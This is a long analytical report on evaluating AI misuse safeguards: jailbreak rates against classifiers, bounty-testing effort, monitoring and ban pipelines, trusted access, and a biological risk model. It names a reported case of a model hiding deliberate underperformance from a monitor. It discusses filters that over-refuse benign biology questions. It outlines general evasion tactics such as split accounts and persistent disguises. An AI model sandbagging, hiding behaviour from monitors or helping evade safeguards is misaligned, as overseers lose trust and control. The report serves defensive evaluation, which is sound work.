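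The researchers also tested different combinations of safeguards against a sample of the prompts people had tried on the prototype. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an added classifier for requests, and 0.5% with classifiers for both requests and answers.

Refusal training alone thus let through 14% of attacks in one test and 86% in the other. The rates probably differ mainly because the tests used different attacks. The automated test contained only prompts that had already worked on a model without safeguards, while most prompts in the human sample got little harmful detail from any model.

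### The 2026 classifiers

Later testing of a practical system went less well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found four jailbreaks for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers that worked on all eight questions in a new set. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find. The researchers then tested three newer designs.

An *exchange classifier* judges the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless by itself. This made the system more robust but raised its cost by 50%. A *cascade* saves money by sending all traffic through a cheap classifier and passing only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a better one.

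The final design replaces the low-compute classifier with a *linear probe*, which uses numbers the chatbot already calculates while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The score is averaged over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe. If the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

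In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that produced answers with at least half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's answers on more than five of the eight questions. A universal jailbreak did so on all eight.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
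| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, but outside experts found some | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None found | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design adds much less to the cost of running a model than the previous generation did: less than 1%, if the previous generation added about as much as the 2025 filters. Cunningham and colleagues overstate the improvement in wrongly refused requests by comparing the final design's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In their own tests, the previous generation wrongly refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

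The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found 8 in 993,000 attempts against the three newer designs combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older one, which is better evidence that the general approach works. But the systems protected different Claude models, and the bounty rules and questions changed between rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

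### Wrongly refused requests

If one conversation in 1,000 is about laboratory biology, a filter could block half of those conversations and still refuse only 0.05% of all traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general use. Developers should therefore report a separate refusal rate for harmless scientific questions. BioTIER's benign score provides this measure.

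Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's cybersecurity filters block requests that are probably harmless to create a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks get only a little past the filter, so if the margin is wide, they reach only harmless material. A wider margin gives more protection but blocks more legitimate users.

In biology, the margin was extremely wide at first. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, announced that the company had rewritten the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Patients could ask about lab results and students about coursework. Anthropic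 acknowledged that professional researchers could not yet use the model for biology, because the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

A developer could get the same 85% fall in false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, so the fall is an improvement only if the filter still catches as much as before. Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no figures. The BioTIER results for Opus 5.5 are more informative. In one week its benign score rose by 19 points, while its hazardous score stayed near 99%. The filter seems to have become better at distinguishing benign questions from hazardous ones, at least when users ask them plainly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved, refusing many more hazardous prompts with little change in its benign score.

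After the improvement, Opus 5.5 still left more than 40% of benign prompts unanswered. Many of those were probably close to dangerous subjects, but the benchmark's developers think everyone should get answers to them.

### Effort as a measure of robustness

Unlike a fixed test, attackers adapt when safeguards change. They notice what fails, try something else, and share what works. When developers train a model to resist every jailbreak they know about, its score on those jailbreaks improves, even if new ones are as easy to find as before.

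For example, in June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a technique for getting around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. That figure doesn't measure resistance to new techniques, and Anthropic thinks full resistance to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". To cover both known and new techniques, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then against new attacks from its latest automated attackers.

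The amount of work needed to defeat a safeguard is a better measure than a refusal rate because it accounts for attackers' ability to adapt, and because developers can't improve it by adding easy questions to the test. Developers can report how many hours skilled people spent attacking the safeguard, how many attempts they made, and when they first succeeded. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found that the first serious jailbreak of the cascade with a probe took 30 hours, which indicates how much time an attacker must be prepared to spend.

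The rule for zero failures also applies to hours of testing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a steady rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 3 per 1,736 hours, or about one every 580 hours. One person working full time would need roughly 15 weeks to work 580 hours, and ten people would need a week and a half.

However, the total number of hours matters less than the skill of the best testers and how long they keep going. Participants in the 2025 programme averaged about 26 hours each, so few of them could have found an attack like the universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, which took one person 100 hours. For the basic cascade, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that the paid testers had missed, although the experts needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

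Other features of the bounty programmes affect the estimate in both directions. In 2025, testers knew how the safeguards worked and learned which answers had passed, so they had more help than a real attacker could expect. But they earned the bounty once an answer had half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's, so they had no reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many of their high-scoring answers were much less useful than the scores indicated.

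A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. A large drop in accuracy makes a jailbreak less useful to an attacker, but the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less. Sudarshan and Righetti therefore recommend that developers report both how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

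In June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria and began working on a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The first two would distinguish a jailbreak that reaches only the safety margin from a universal one, whereas a refusal rate counts each as one failure. In its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards.

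### Whether layers multiply

If refusals fail on 5% of attacks and a classifier fails on 2%, multiplying the two gives 0.1%, or one attack in 1,000.

That figure assumes that the two layers fail independently, and it is too low if the same attacks tend to defeat both. The combined failure rate is the refusals' failure rate multiplied by the classifier's failure rate *on the attacks that got past the refusals*. Suppose every attack that defeats the classifier also defeats the refusals. Of 100 attacks, five get past the refusals, and two of those five get past the classifier. The combination then fails 2% of the time, which is 20 times the rate calculated by assuming independence, and the refusals add no protection beyond what the classifier provides alone.

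Published evidence suggests that safeguards often miss the same things. The theme that most models missed in BioTIER was a weak point for products from ten companies. Those products are not layers of one system, but if rival companies overlook the same subject, two safeguards that one company builds from the same rules may well share a gap too.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for overlap between safeguards within one system. Two separate classifiers tended to flag the same attacks, and combining them helped only modestly. The probe overlapped less with them, and combining it with the larger classifier helped much more, while using less computation than running both classifiers. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the advantage probably came from the probe's different source of information, the chatbot's internal calculations. A second layer is likely to add more if it works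 differently from the first.

Testers can also measure overlap directly by collecting the attacks that get past one layer and running the next layer on those. In the 2025 comparison, 14% of attacks got past refusal training, 2% also got past the classifier for requests, and 0.5% got past all three layers. The classifier for answers missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the first two layers. The multiplication should use this rate instead of the classifier's failure rate on attacks in general.

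Red teamers then need to attack the full combination, because people who know there are two layers will look for an attack that defeats both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a guide from an industry group, did not recommend a best combination of safeguards, because measuring how well safeguards resist new attacks was still an active area of research.

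If refusals and a classifier each stop 300 of 300 test attacks, the upper bound on each one's failure rate is about 1%. Without evidence that the failures are independent, the developer can claim only that the combined failure rate is below about 1%, not below the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two bounds. Multiplying them is especially tempting when tests are small.

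## Testing usage monitoring, account enforcement and access limits

Some harmful requests will get past both a model's refusals and its filters, and the developer then depends on usage monitoring to catch the people responsible. Testers can measure a refusal rate in an afternoon. Monitoring is harder to test because it involves human staff, can take weeks to produce a result, and is meant to find people who are extremely rare.

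### From a suspicious request to a consequence

A customer might spend three weeks asking a chatbot why his virus cultures keep dying, in language vague enough to get past the filter. The company can act only if it has a record of those conversations, an automated monitor flags the account, and a reviewer reads enough to decide whether the customer is a student or a threat. If he is a threat, the company can ban him and report him to the authorities. It also needs to fix the weakness he used, because other people may be using it too.

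Each step needs its own measure.

| Step | What to measure | Why the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Share of traffic that the monitors cover | A high average can hide exempt customers |
| Automated flag | *Recall*, the share of misuse that gets flagged, and *precision*, the share of flags that are right | Nobody knows the true amount of misuse |
| Human review | Time from flag to decision, and share of decisions that are right | A typical time can hide a few very slow cases |
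| Ban | Time from the first harmful answer to the ban, and share of banned users who return | Many bans may mean good detection or a lot of misuse |
| Report to authorities | Time from decision to report, and share of reports that lead to action | Authorities may never tell the company what they did |
| Repair | Time from the first use of a jailbreak to the fix | The clock often starts only when the company learns of the jailbreak |

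Many of these measures resemble those in OpenAI's 2025 framework, but the only measure it suggests for repairs is the time taken to patch a "new known jailbreak", which excludes the time before the company learns of the jailbreak. If a jailbreak circulates for two weeks before the company hears of it, and engineers then fix it in a day, the time to patch is one day, but users had 15 days to exploit it.

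Coverage matters because OpenAI's worst publicly known incident of 2026 involved a model that nobody was monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had left monitoring off because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's newer system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity by the model itself, mainly during training and internal use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar target for catching users who misuse its products.

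A company also has options short of a ban, such as the broader refusals that OpenAI uses for high-risk accounts on GPT-6 Astra. These options help when the evidence is too weak to close an account. They also make a false alarm less harmful, since an innocent biologist loses some answers instead of all access.

### Twenty malicious users among ten million

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when malicious users are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 20 of whom are trying to build a weapon, and its monitor flags 95% of the malicious users and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 19 malicious users and about 10,000 others.

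The monitor catches 19 of the 20, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people, which is 0.1% of 10 million. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is about 0.2%, or one correct flag in roughly 530. If a reviewer can handle 200 cases a day, reviewing the flags takes about 50 reviewer-days. That is manageable if the monitor produces this many flags once a month, but if it does so every day, the company needs 50 reviewers working daily.

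The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the malicious users and mistake 1% of the innocent users for malicious ones, the company bans 17 malicious users and 100 innocent ones.

A second screening stage can help a lot. The company could run a slower, more expensive model on only the flagged accounts, reading each account's whole history instead of a single exchange. Suppose this model keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

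| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users sent to reviewers | 19 | About 17 |
| Innocent users sent to reviewers | About 10,000 | About 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.2% | About 8% |
| Reviewer-days | 50 | About 1 |
| Malicious users banned | About 17 | About 15 |
| Innocent users banned | About 100 | About 2 |

But two more malicious users escape detection. The company could catch some of them by making the first stage more sensitive, since it can now tolerate more false alarms there.

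The 2% figure must be measured on accounts the first stage has already flagged. These are the difficult cases, such as virologists and novelists writing about plagues, and a second model trained on the same examples may wrongly flag them for the same reasons as the first. Testing on ordinary traffic would make the second stage look much better than it is.

The second stage also protects privacy. With one stage, staff read the conversations of about 530 innocent people for each malicious user they find, and some of those conversations will be about illnesses or unpublished research. With two stages, they read the conversations of about 12 innocent people. A developer could publish this ratio without revealing anything about how its monitors work.

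### When monitoring can replace prevention

Whether a developer can rely on monitoring alone, as OpenAI's framework allows, depends mostly on how many answers the attacker needs.

A weak monitor can be enough when it has many chances to catch a user. A novice trying to grow a virus might need help in 40 separate sessions over eight weeks. If the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each session, independently of the others, the chance that it flags at least one is 98.5% (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). On average, the first flag comes around the tenth session, in the second week. Even if review takes several days, the company can close the account long before the work is finished.

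If an expert lacks only one fact, the same monitor has a 10% chance of detecting the request for it, and by then the expert has the answer, so a ban comes too late. The only useful step left is to report the expert to the authorities, which helps only if the company knows who the person is and the authorities act in time.

A criminal who uses a model to run a cyber intrusion over several days gives the developer time to intervene, but one who asks for a single working attack program may need nothing more from the model. When one answer is enough to cause harm, monitoring can deter people who fear being identified and can reveal a weakness that needs fixing, but the developer still has to stop the model from giving that answer.

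The calculation for the novice also overstates the chance of detection, because the sessions are not independent. A disguise that gets past the monitor once, such as presenting everything as work on a harmless vaccine strain, may get past it 40 times in a row. A developer that relies on repeated chances to catch a user should therefore test monitoring with whole campaigns, in which a tester keeps up one disguise for weeks, and report how far the tester got before someone closed the account.

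### Split accounts and banned users who return

An attacker can also split the work across accounts. If the novice spreads the 40 sessions over ten accounts, each account has only four, and the monitor has about a 34% chance of flagging it. The monitor will probably flag three or four of the ten, and the novice can keep using the rest unless the company works out that they belong to the same person. Splitting is even more effective against a monitor that looks for patterns within an account, because no single account contains the pattern.

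A company can link accounts by comparing payment details, phone numbers, devices and network addresses, or by looking for conversations that continue from one account to another. Determined attackers can get around much of this. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, companies that copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. They need so many answers that the developer has a large pattern to look for. Someone seeking help with a weapon might need only ten accounts, which would be much harder to notice.

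A ban is weak if the banned person can sign up again. The identity checks that OpenAI's framework suggests are meant to stop banned users from creating new accounts "at scale". That standard suits spam, fraud and influence operations, which need many accounts, but one new account may be enough for biological misuse. A more relevant test would be to ban a group of testers and record how many return within a week, what it cost them, and how long their new accounts last.

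Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but a company that demanded a passport from every user would lose customers and collect a lot of sensitive data. Developers have mostly reserved strict checks for people who want access to a model's more dangerous abilities.

### Customers whose data is not kept

Some business customers have *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital may need this to protect patients' privacy, and a security company may not want records of unrepaired flaws in its clients' systems stored elsewhere. A filter can still block an exchange as it happens, but reviewers can't read the exchange later, and the developer can't connect requests made on different days.

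Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring by default. Even then, an investigation can miss people who used a jailbreak. If the company learns of the jailbreak 40 days after it was first used, it can no longer search the first ten days of conversations, unless it has kept flagged ones for longer.

Anthropic has designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who won't let it retain their data. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, where automated monitoring runs on it. By default, the customer does any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

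This arrangement should work reasonably well against a rogue employee at an honest company, because the employer wants to catch that person too. It works much less well if the organisation is a front, or if the rogue employee is the one who reviews the flags. A developer relying on it would need to show that customers can't switch off the monitoring and that serious flags reach someone outside the customer's control.

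As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* allows eligible members of the company's cybersecurity access programme who already have zero retention to keep it for that model until the system is ready. Some of the people with the fewest restrictions on what they can ask therefore also leave the fewest records. Anthropic has vetted them, which may justify the exemption, but preventing misuse by these customers then depends mostly on that vetting.

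### Who gets trusted access

*Trusted access* gives vetted users abilities that a developer withholds from the public. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI shifting from restricting what its models can do in cybersecurity towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

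| Programme | Who can get in | What changes for them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive security work | No system-level cyber filters, but the model still refuses some requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved users doing authorised vulnerability research and security testing | Specialised cyber models that refuse much less |
| OpenAI, life sciences special access | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on topics with both good and harmful uses |
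| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide, since September 2026 | A specialised model for biology and drug discovery |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams | Reduced cyber safeguards on several Claude models, including Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Biology safeguards designed for professional research, with all others unchanged |

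A developer should report what each access tier unlocks for each model, because a tier's name doesn't show how far the safeguards have been lifted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference because it removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused these requests. A month later, on a different test, the same tier made a very large difference to Astra.

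In biology, some limits apply to everyone. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows more detailed answers but still blocks help with turning a biological agent into a weapon, and OpenAI still monitors the accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists three conditions for access to that model. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. The model was at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States, but a September 11 update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced its worldwide expansion.

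### What a developer has to show about vetted users

When a developer lifts safeguards for a group, it has to base its case for safety on evidence about the people in that group. Much of this evidence comes from the applicant in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which calls for a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation declares which protections it has, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents and suspend access at any time.

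These terms are sensible, and they give an institution a legal reason to take care. But the 24 hours begin only when someone at the institution suspects something, so a laboratory that never looks at how its staff use the model can comply without ever reporting anything.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI also checks identities and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, 2026, it has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. The keys don't stop members from lending their accounts to friends or misusing the accounts themselves.

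Monitoring should be easier in a small vetted group. With 5,000 users instead of 10 million, a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce five false flags, and a reviewer could check every account in 25 working days. But the false alarm rate will be higher than 0.1%, because a security researcher with permission to write attack programs routinely makes the kinds of requests the public monitor is designed to catch. For these users, the monitor has to compare each request with the approved purpose. A vaccine laboratory that starts asking about an unrelated toxin is suspicious, even if another approved laboratory asks the same question every week.

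The less restricted models also need their own safety tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations had concentrated on standard public releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted access. Its first priority is for developers to evaluate the biological risks of trusted access directly. There was a similar gap in cybersecurity when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, announcing a High rating and promising to publish a system card with further evaluations later. OpenAI documented the model's successor better from the start. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* linked to a system card when the model came out on November 5.

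A developer could test its vetting by submitting fake applications. Some could come from an invented laboratory with a convincing website, and others could use a real scientist's name, with that scientist's permission. The share approved would directly measure how often the identity checks fail to catch such applications. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a figure.

### How an outsider could check monitoring

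There is much less public evidence about monitoring than about refusals. OpenAI has published the measures it might use, the conditions for its access programmes, and accounts of misuse it has disrupted, including influence operations. These accounts show that its investigators catch some offenders, but they can't show what share. GovAI also found limited visibility into how companies monitor, escalate and respond to findings about biological risk.

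An outside tester could get better evidence with planted accounts. Senior managers agree to the test, but the monitoring staff don't know about it. Testers act out realistic misuse campaigns over several weeks, using harmless substitutes for the most dangerous material, and record when the company flags, restricts and bans each account. After a ban, they try to regain access. This is the only practical way to estimate recall, the share of offenders the company catches, because the tester knows how many offenders there are.

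The number of planted accounts limits what the test can prove. If the company catches all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, at the same 95% confidence level used for refusal tests. Catching 60 out of 60 would lower that upper limit to about 5%. Testers also need a separate device, network and payment method for each account. Otherwise the company may catch one account and find the rest through the shared office connection, which would make its monitoring look better than it is.

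An auditor can read *sampled logs* from a random set of flagged accounts to estimate precision and see whether reviewers made sound decisions. A random sample of unflagged accounts would be unlikely to include missed offenders. In the example with 10 million users, even if the monitor had missed all 20 malicious ones, a sample of 10,000 accounts would have only about a one in 50 chance of including any of them. The auditor would do better to sample accounts that scored just below the flagging threshold. Because the logs contain private conversations, auditors might work inside the company's systems on records without names. For customers with zero retention, the developer has no logs to sample.

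*Timed drills* test whether staff respond to alerts and how quickly. The tester triggers a realistic alert without warning, perhaps late on a Friday, and times each step until someone closes the account. The slowest responses matter most because an attacker may need only one. The median can miss them. If nine drills take an hour and the tenth takes two weeks, the median is still one hour. In 2025, OpenAI "deprioritized" its safety drills in favour of continuous red teaming of its safeguards. Red teaming can test whether a monitor raises an alert, but it tests the response only if the exercise includes the people on duty.

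An auditor can also review *enforcement records*. The auditor would choose a random sample from a complete list of bans and check how long each ban took, whether the company found linked accounts, whether it reported serious cases, and whether it fixed the weakness involved. The auditor has to choose the sample, since a company would naturally pick its best investigations. The records don't include offenders nobody noticed, so this method can supplement planted accounts but not replace them.

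No outside body appears to have published results from any of these four checks on OpenAI's or Anthropic's misuse monitoring. The nearest public example is a model evaluation, for which OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier trusted-access model, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could examine its cyber abilities and safeguards. Government testers can learn a lot about what the model will do for a vetted user this way. To learn how quickly OpenAI would notice a vetted user who had turned malicious, they would also have to test the company's staff.

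## Estimating the risk that remains

Tests of refusals, filters and monitoring show how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat. The remaining risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how long they keep trying, what they could do without the model, and how much damage they would cause if they succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

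In 2025, the AI Security Institute and collaborators from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT tried to connect safeguard tests to a release decision with an example safety case. It is the most explicit published attempt to do so, and it describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

### The claims and their evidence

The developer's main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk from a certain class of harms above a preset limit. This claim depends on several smaller ones.

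| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Only one route to harm could push the risk over the limit | Experts' reading of the capability evaluations |
| The tests do not overstate how long real attackers would need | Paid testers who are more skilled than novices and have at least the same resources, working on requests that experts consider representative |
| The estimate of how much account bans slow attackers down is cautious | A separate test of bans, adjusted for illegal tricks that testers can't use |
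| The risk model gives an upper estimate for at least the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly fail | Cautious inputs from experts, and simulations |
| The developer will correct the deployment within a month of finding that the risk is too high | Written procedures |
| The safeguards will stay in place or improve | Written commitments, and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

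If all six claims hold and the current estimate is below the limit, the top claim follows. But red teaming directly supports only a small part of the argument, and expert judgement supports most of the rest.

The paper also has to assume that the assistant behaves in tests as it will in use. One reason it gives is that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor when told to. The other reason, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices make pathogens, still seems sound.

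An argument with this many parts can easily fail somewhere. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that high confidence in a top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the six claims, and they are independent, it can be only about 74% sure that all six are true. To be 95% sure of all six, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. The claims probably aren't independent, since the same experts support several of them, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If a claim is false, the developer hasn't shown that the risk is within the limit, though it may still be.

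### How the model turns delay into harm

The centre of the safety case is a formula for the harm to expect in a year:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

- *R* is the expected harm per year, for example in deaths.
- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt.
- *t* is the time someone spends on an attempt.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time *t* on it.
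- *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. It is high at the lengths of time after which many of them stop.

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, including those who give up early. Multiplying this average by *a* gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that number by *D* gives the expected harm per year.

The developer needs *p*(*t*) for three cases: a world without the assistant, the assistant without safeguards, and the assistant with safeguards. The uplift is *R* for the safeguarded assistant minus *R* for no assistant. This definition does not settle whether a world without the assistant is the right comparison.

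The risk model represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards would make *Q* harmful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Red teamers estimate *E*(*r*), the extra days needed to get past the safeguards for those *r* requests. With safeguards, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success. For example, at two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, they take 60 days, and many people may have given up by then.

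### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. Of those who try, 80% persist for 30 days and 20% for 180 days. Without AI, the chance of success is zero after 30 days and 0.5% after 180. With an unsafeguarded model, the chance after *t* days is 2% × *t*/180, or 0.33% after 30 days and 2% after 180.

Without AI, the expected number of deaths per year is 10 × 1,000 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.005), or 10. The same calculation gives the other rows.

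| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 180 days | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 0.5% | 10 | – |
| Unsafeguarded model | 0.33% | 2% | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 0.17% | 1% | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| Safeguards multiply the time by six | 0.06% | 0.5%, without AI | 14.4 | 4.4 |

If the limit is an uplift of 5 deaths per year, the developer can release the model only with the stronger safeguards. Doubling the time attackers need removes more than half of the uplift but leaves it far above the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would need to slow attackers down by a factor of at least 5.3.

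In the last row, people who persist for 180 days would have only a 0.33% chance of success with the model, so they fall back on other methods, which give them a 0.5% chance. The published formula doesn't include this fallback. As a result, a tenfold slowdown would reduce expected deaths to 6.7, and a heavily safeguarded model would seem to make the world safer than having no model. That could really happen if attackers wasted months on a chatbot that refused them, but a developer shouldn't count on it.

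The published formula for the world without AI also contains a mistake. It uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, although the accompanying definitions specify the curve without AI. In this example, the formula as published would give 66.7 deaths for a world without AI, so even the weaker safeguards would appear to save 33 lives a year.

How the delay is spread over time matters as well as its size. Suppose the only way past the safeguards is a universal jailbreak that takes 25 days to find and then works on every request. People who persist for 30 days have five useful days left, the same as with a sixfold slowdown. But people who persist for 180 days have 155, and their chance of success is 1.7%. The uplift is about 29 deaths per year, almost six times the limit. Developers therefore need to report how long the first harmful answer took and how long each later one took,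 because the time to the first jailbreak is a poor guide to how much help someone who persists for months would get.

### Retesting and the one-month window

A developer can't rely on the estimate it made before release, because many more people will look for jailbreaks afterwards, and some will share what they find. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a new jailbreaking method a month after Anthropic's best classifiers had gone through 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak.

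The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. While the assistant is in use, red teamers keep attacking it, sometimes for months at a time. They can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the black market, as a real attacker could. If the estimate rises above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

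The authors call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they use a simulation to check that it is short enough. In the simulation, people begin their attempts at different times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk takes three months to pass the limit, because people already near the end of an attempt gain little from a new jailbreak.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month window begins only when the developer learns that the risk is too high. The developer can fix the jailbreak in time if the red team finds it after six weeks, but if finding it takes ten weeks, only about three weeks remain and a one-month window is too long.

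The three months also depend on the example inputs and on how far the risk was below the limit initially. In the example, the sixfold safeguards leave an uplift of 4.4, close to the limit of 5. If a universal jailbreak removed that protection overnight, the annual rate of extra deaths would pass 5 within a day. After a month, it would be about 27 from the 30-day group alone. A developer that wants a month to respond has to start well below its limit or explain why it can accept a temporary breach.

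The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A widely shared jailbreak might encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled, the expected harm would eventually double too.

A monthly procedure is too slow for harms that an attacker can cause within days of getting an answer, and the paper leaves such cases as an open problem.

### How good are the experts' guesses?

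Capability evaluations and red teaming provide evidence about the success curves and the time lost to safeguards. Estimates of the number of attempts, the damage per success and people's persistence are mostly guesses, because deliberate biological attacks are rare.

The historical record only loosely bounds the rate of successful attacks. The worked example implies an average of one successful attack per century without AI. Even if no attack had succeeded in the past 20 years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20 years by the rule for tests with no failures, 15 times the rate in the example.

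In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues checked predictions against the results of the laboratory trial of 153 novices. Before the results came out, they asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

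| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The virologists did worst, although the groups were so small that the differences between them are uncertain. Most respondents also expected AI to help much more than it did. A developer that relied on their expectations would have overestimated the danger from models of that time, which is safer than underestimating it.

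But a cautious estimate of uplift should err high on success with AI and low on success without it. The virologists' forecasts were too high on both, so the errors partly cancel. A developer that wants a cautious estimate should ask for the lowest plausible figure for unaided success, which experts may be reluctant to give if they overestimate novices' abilities.

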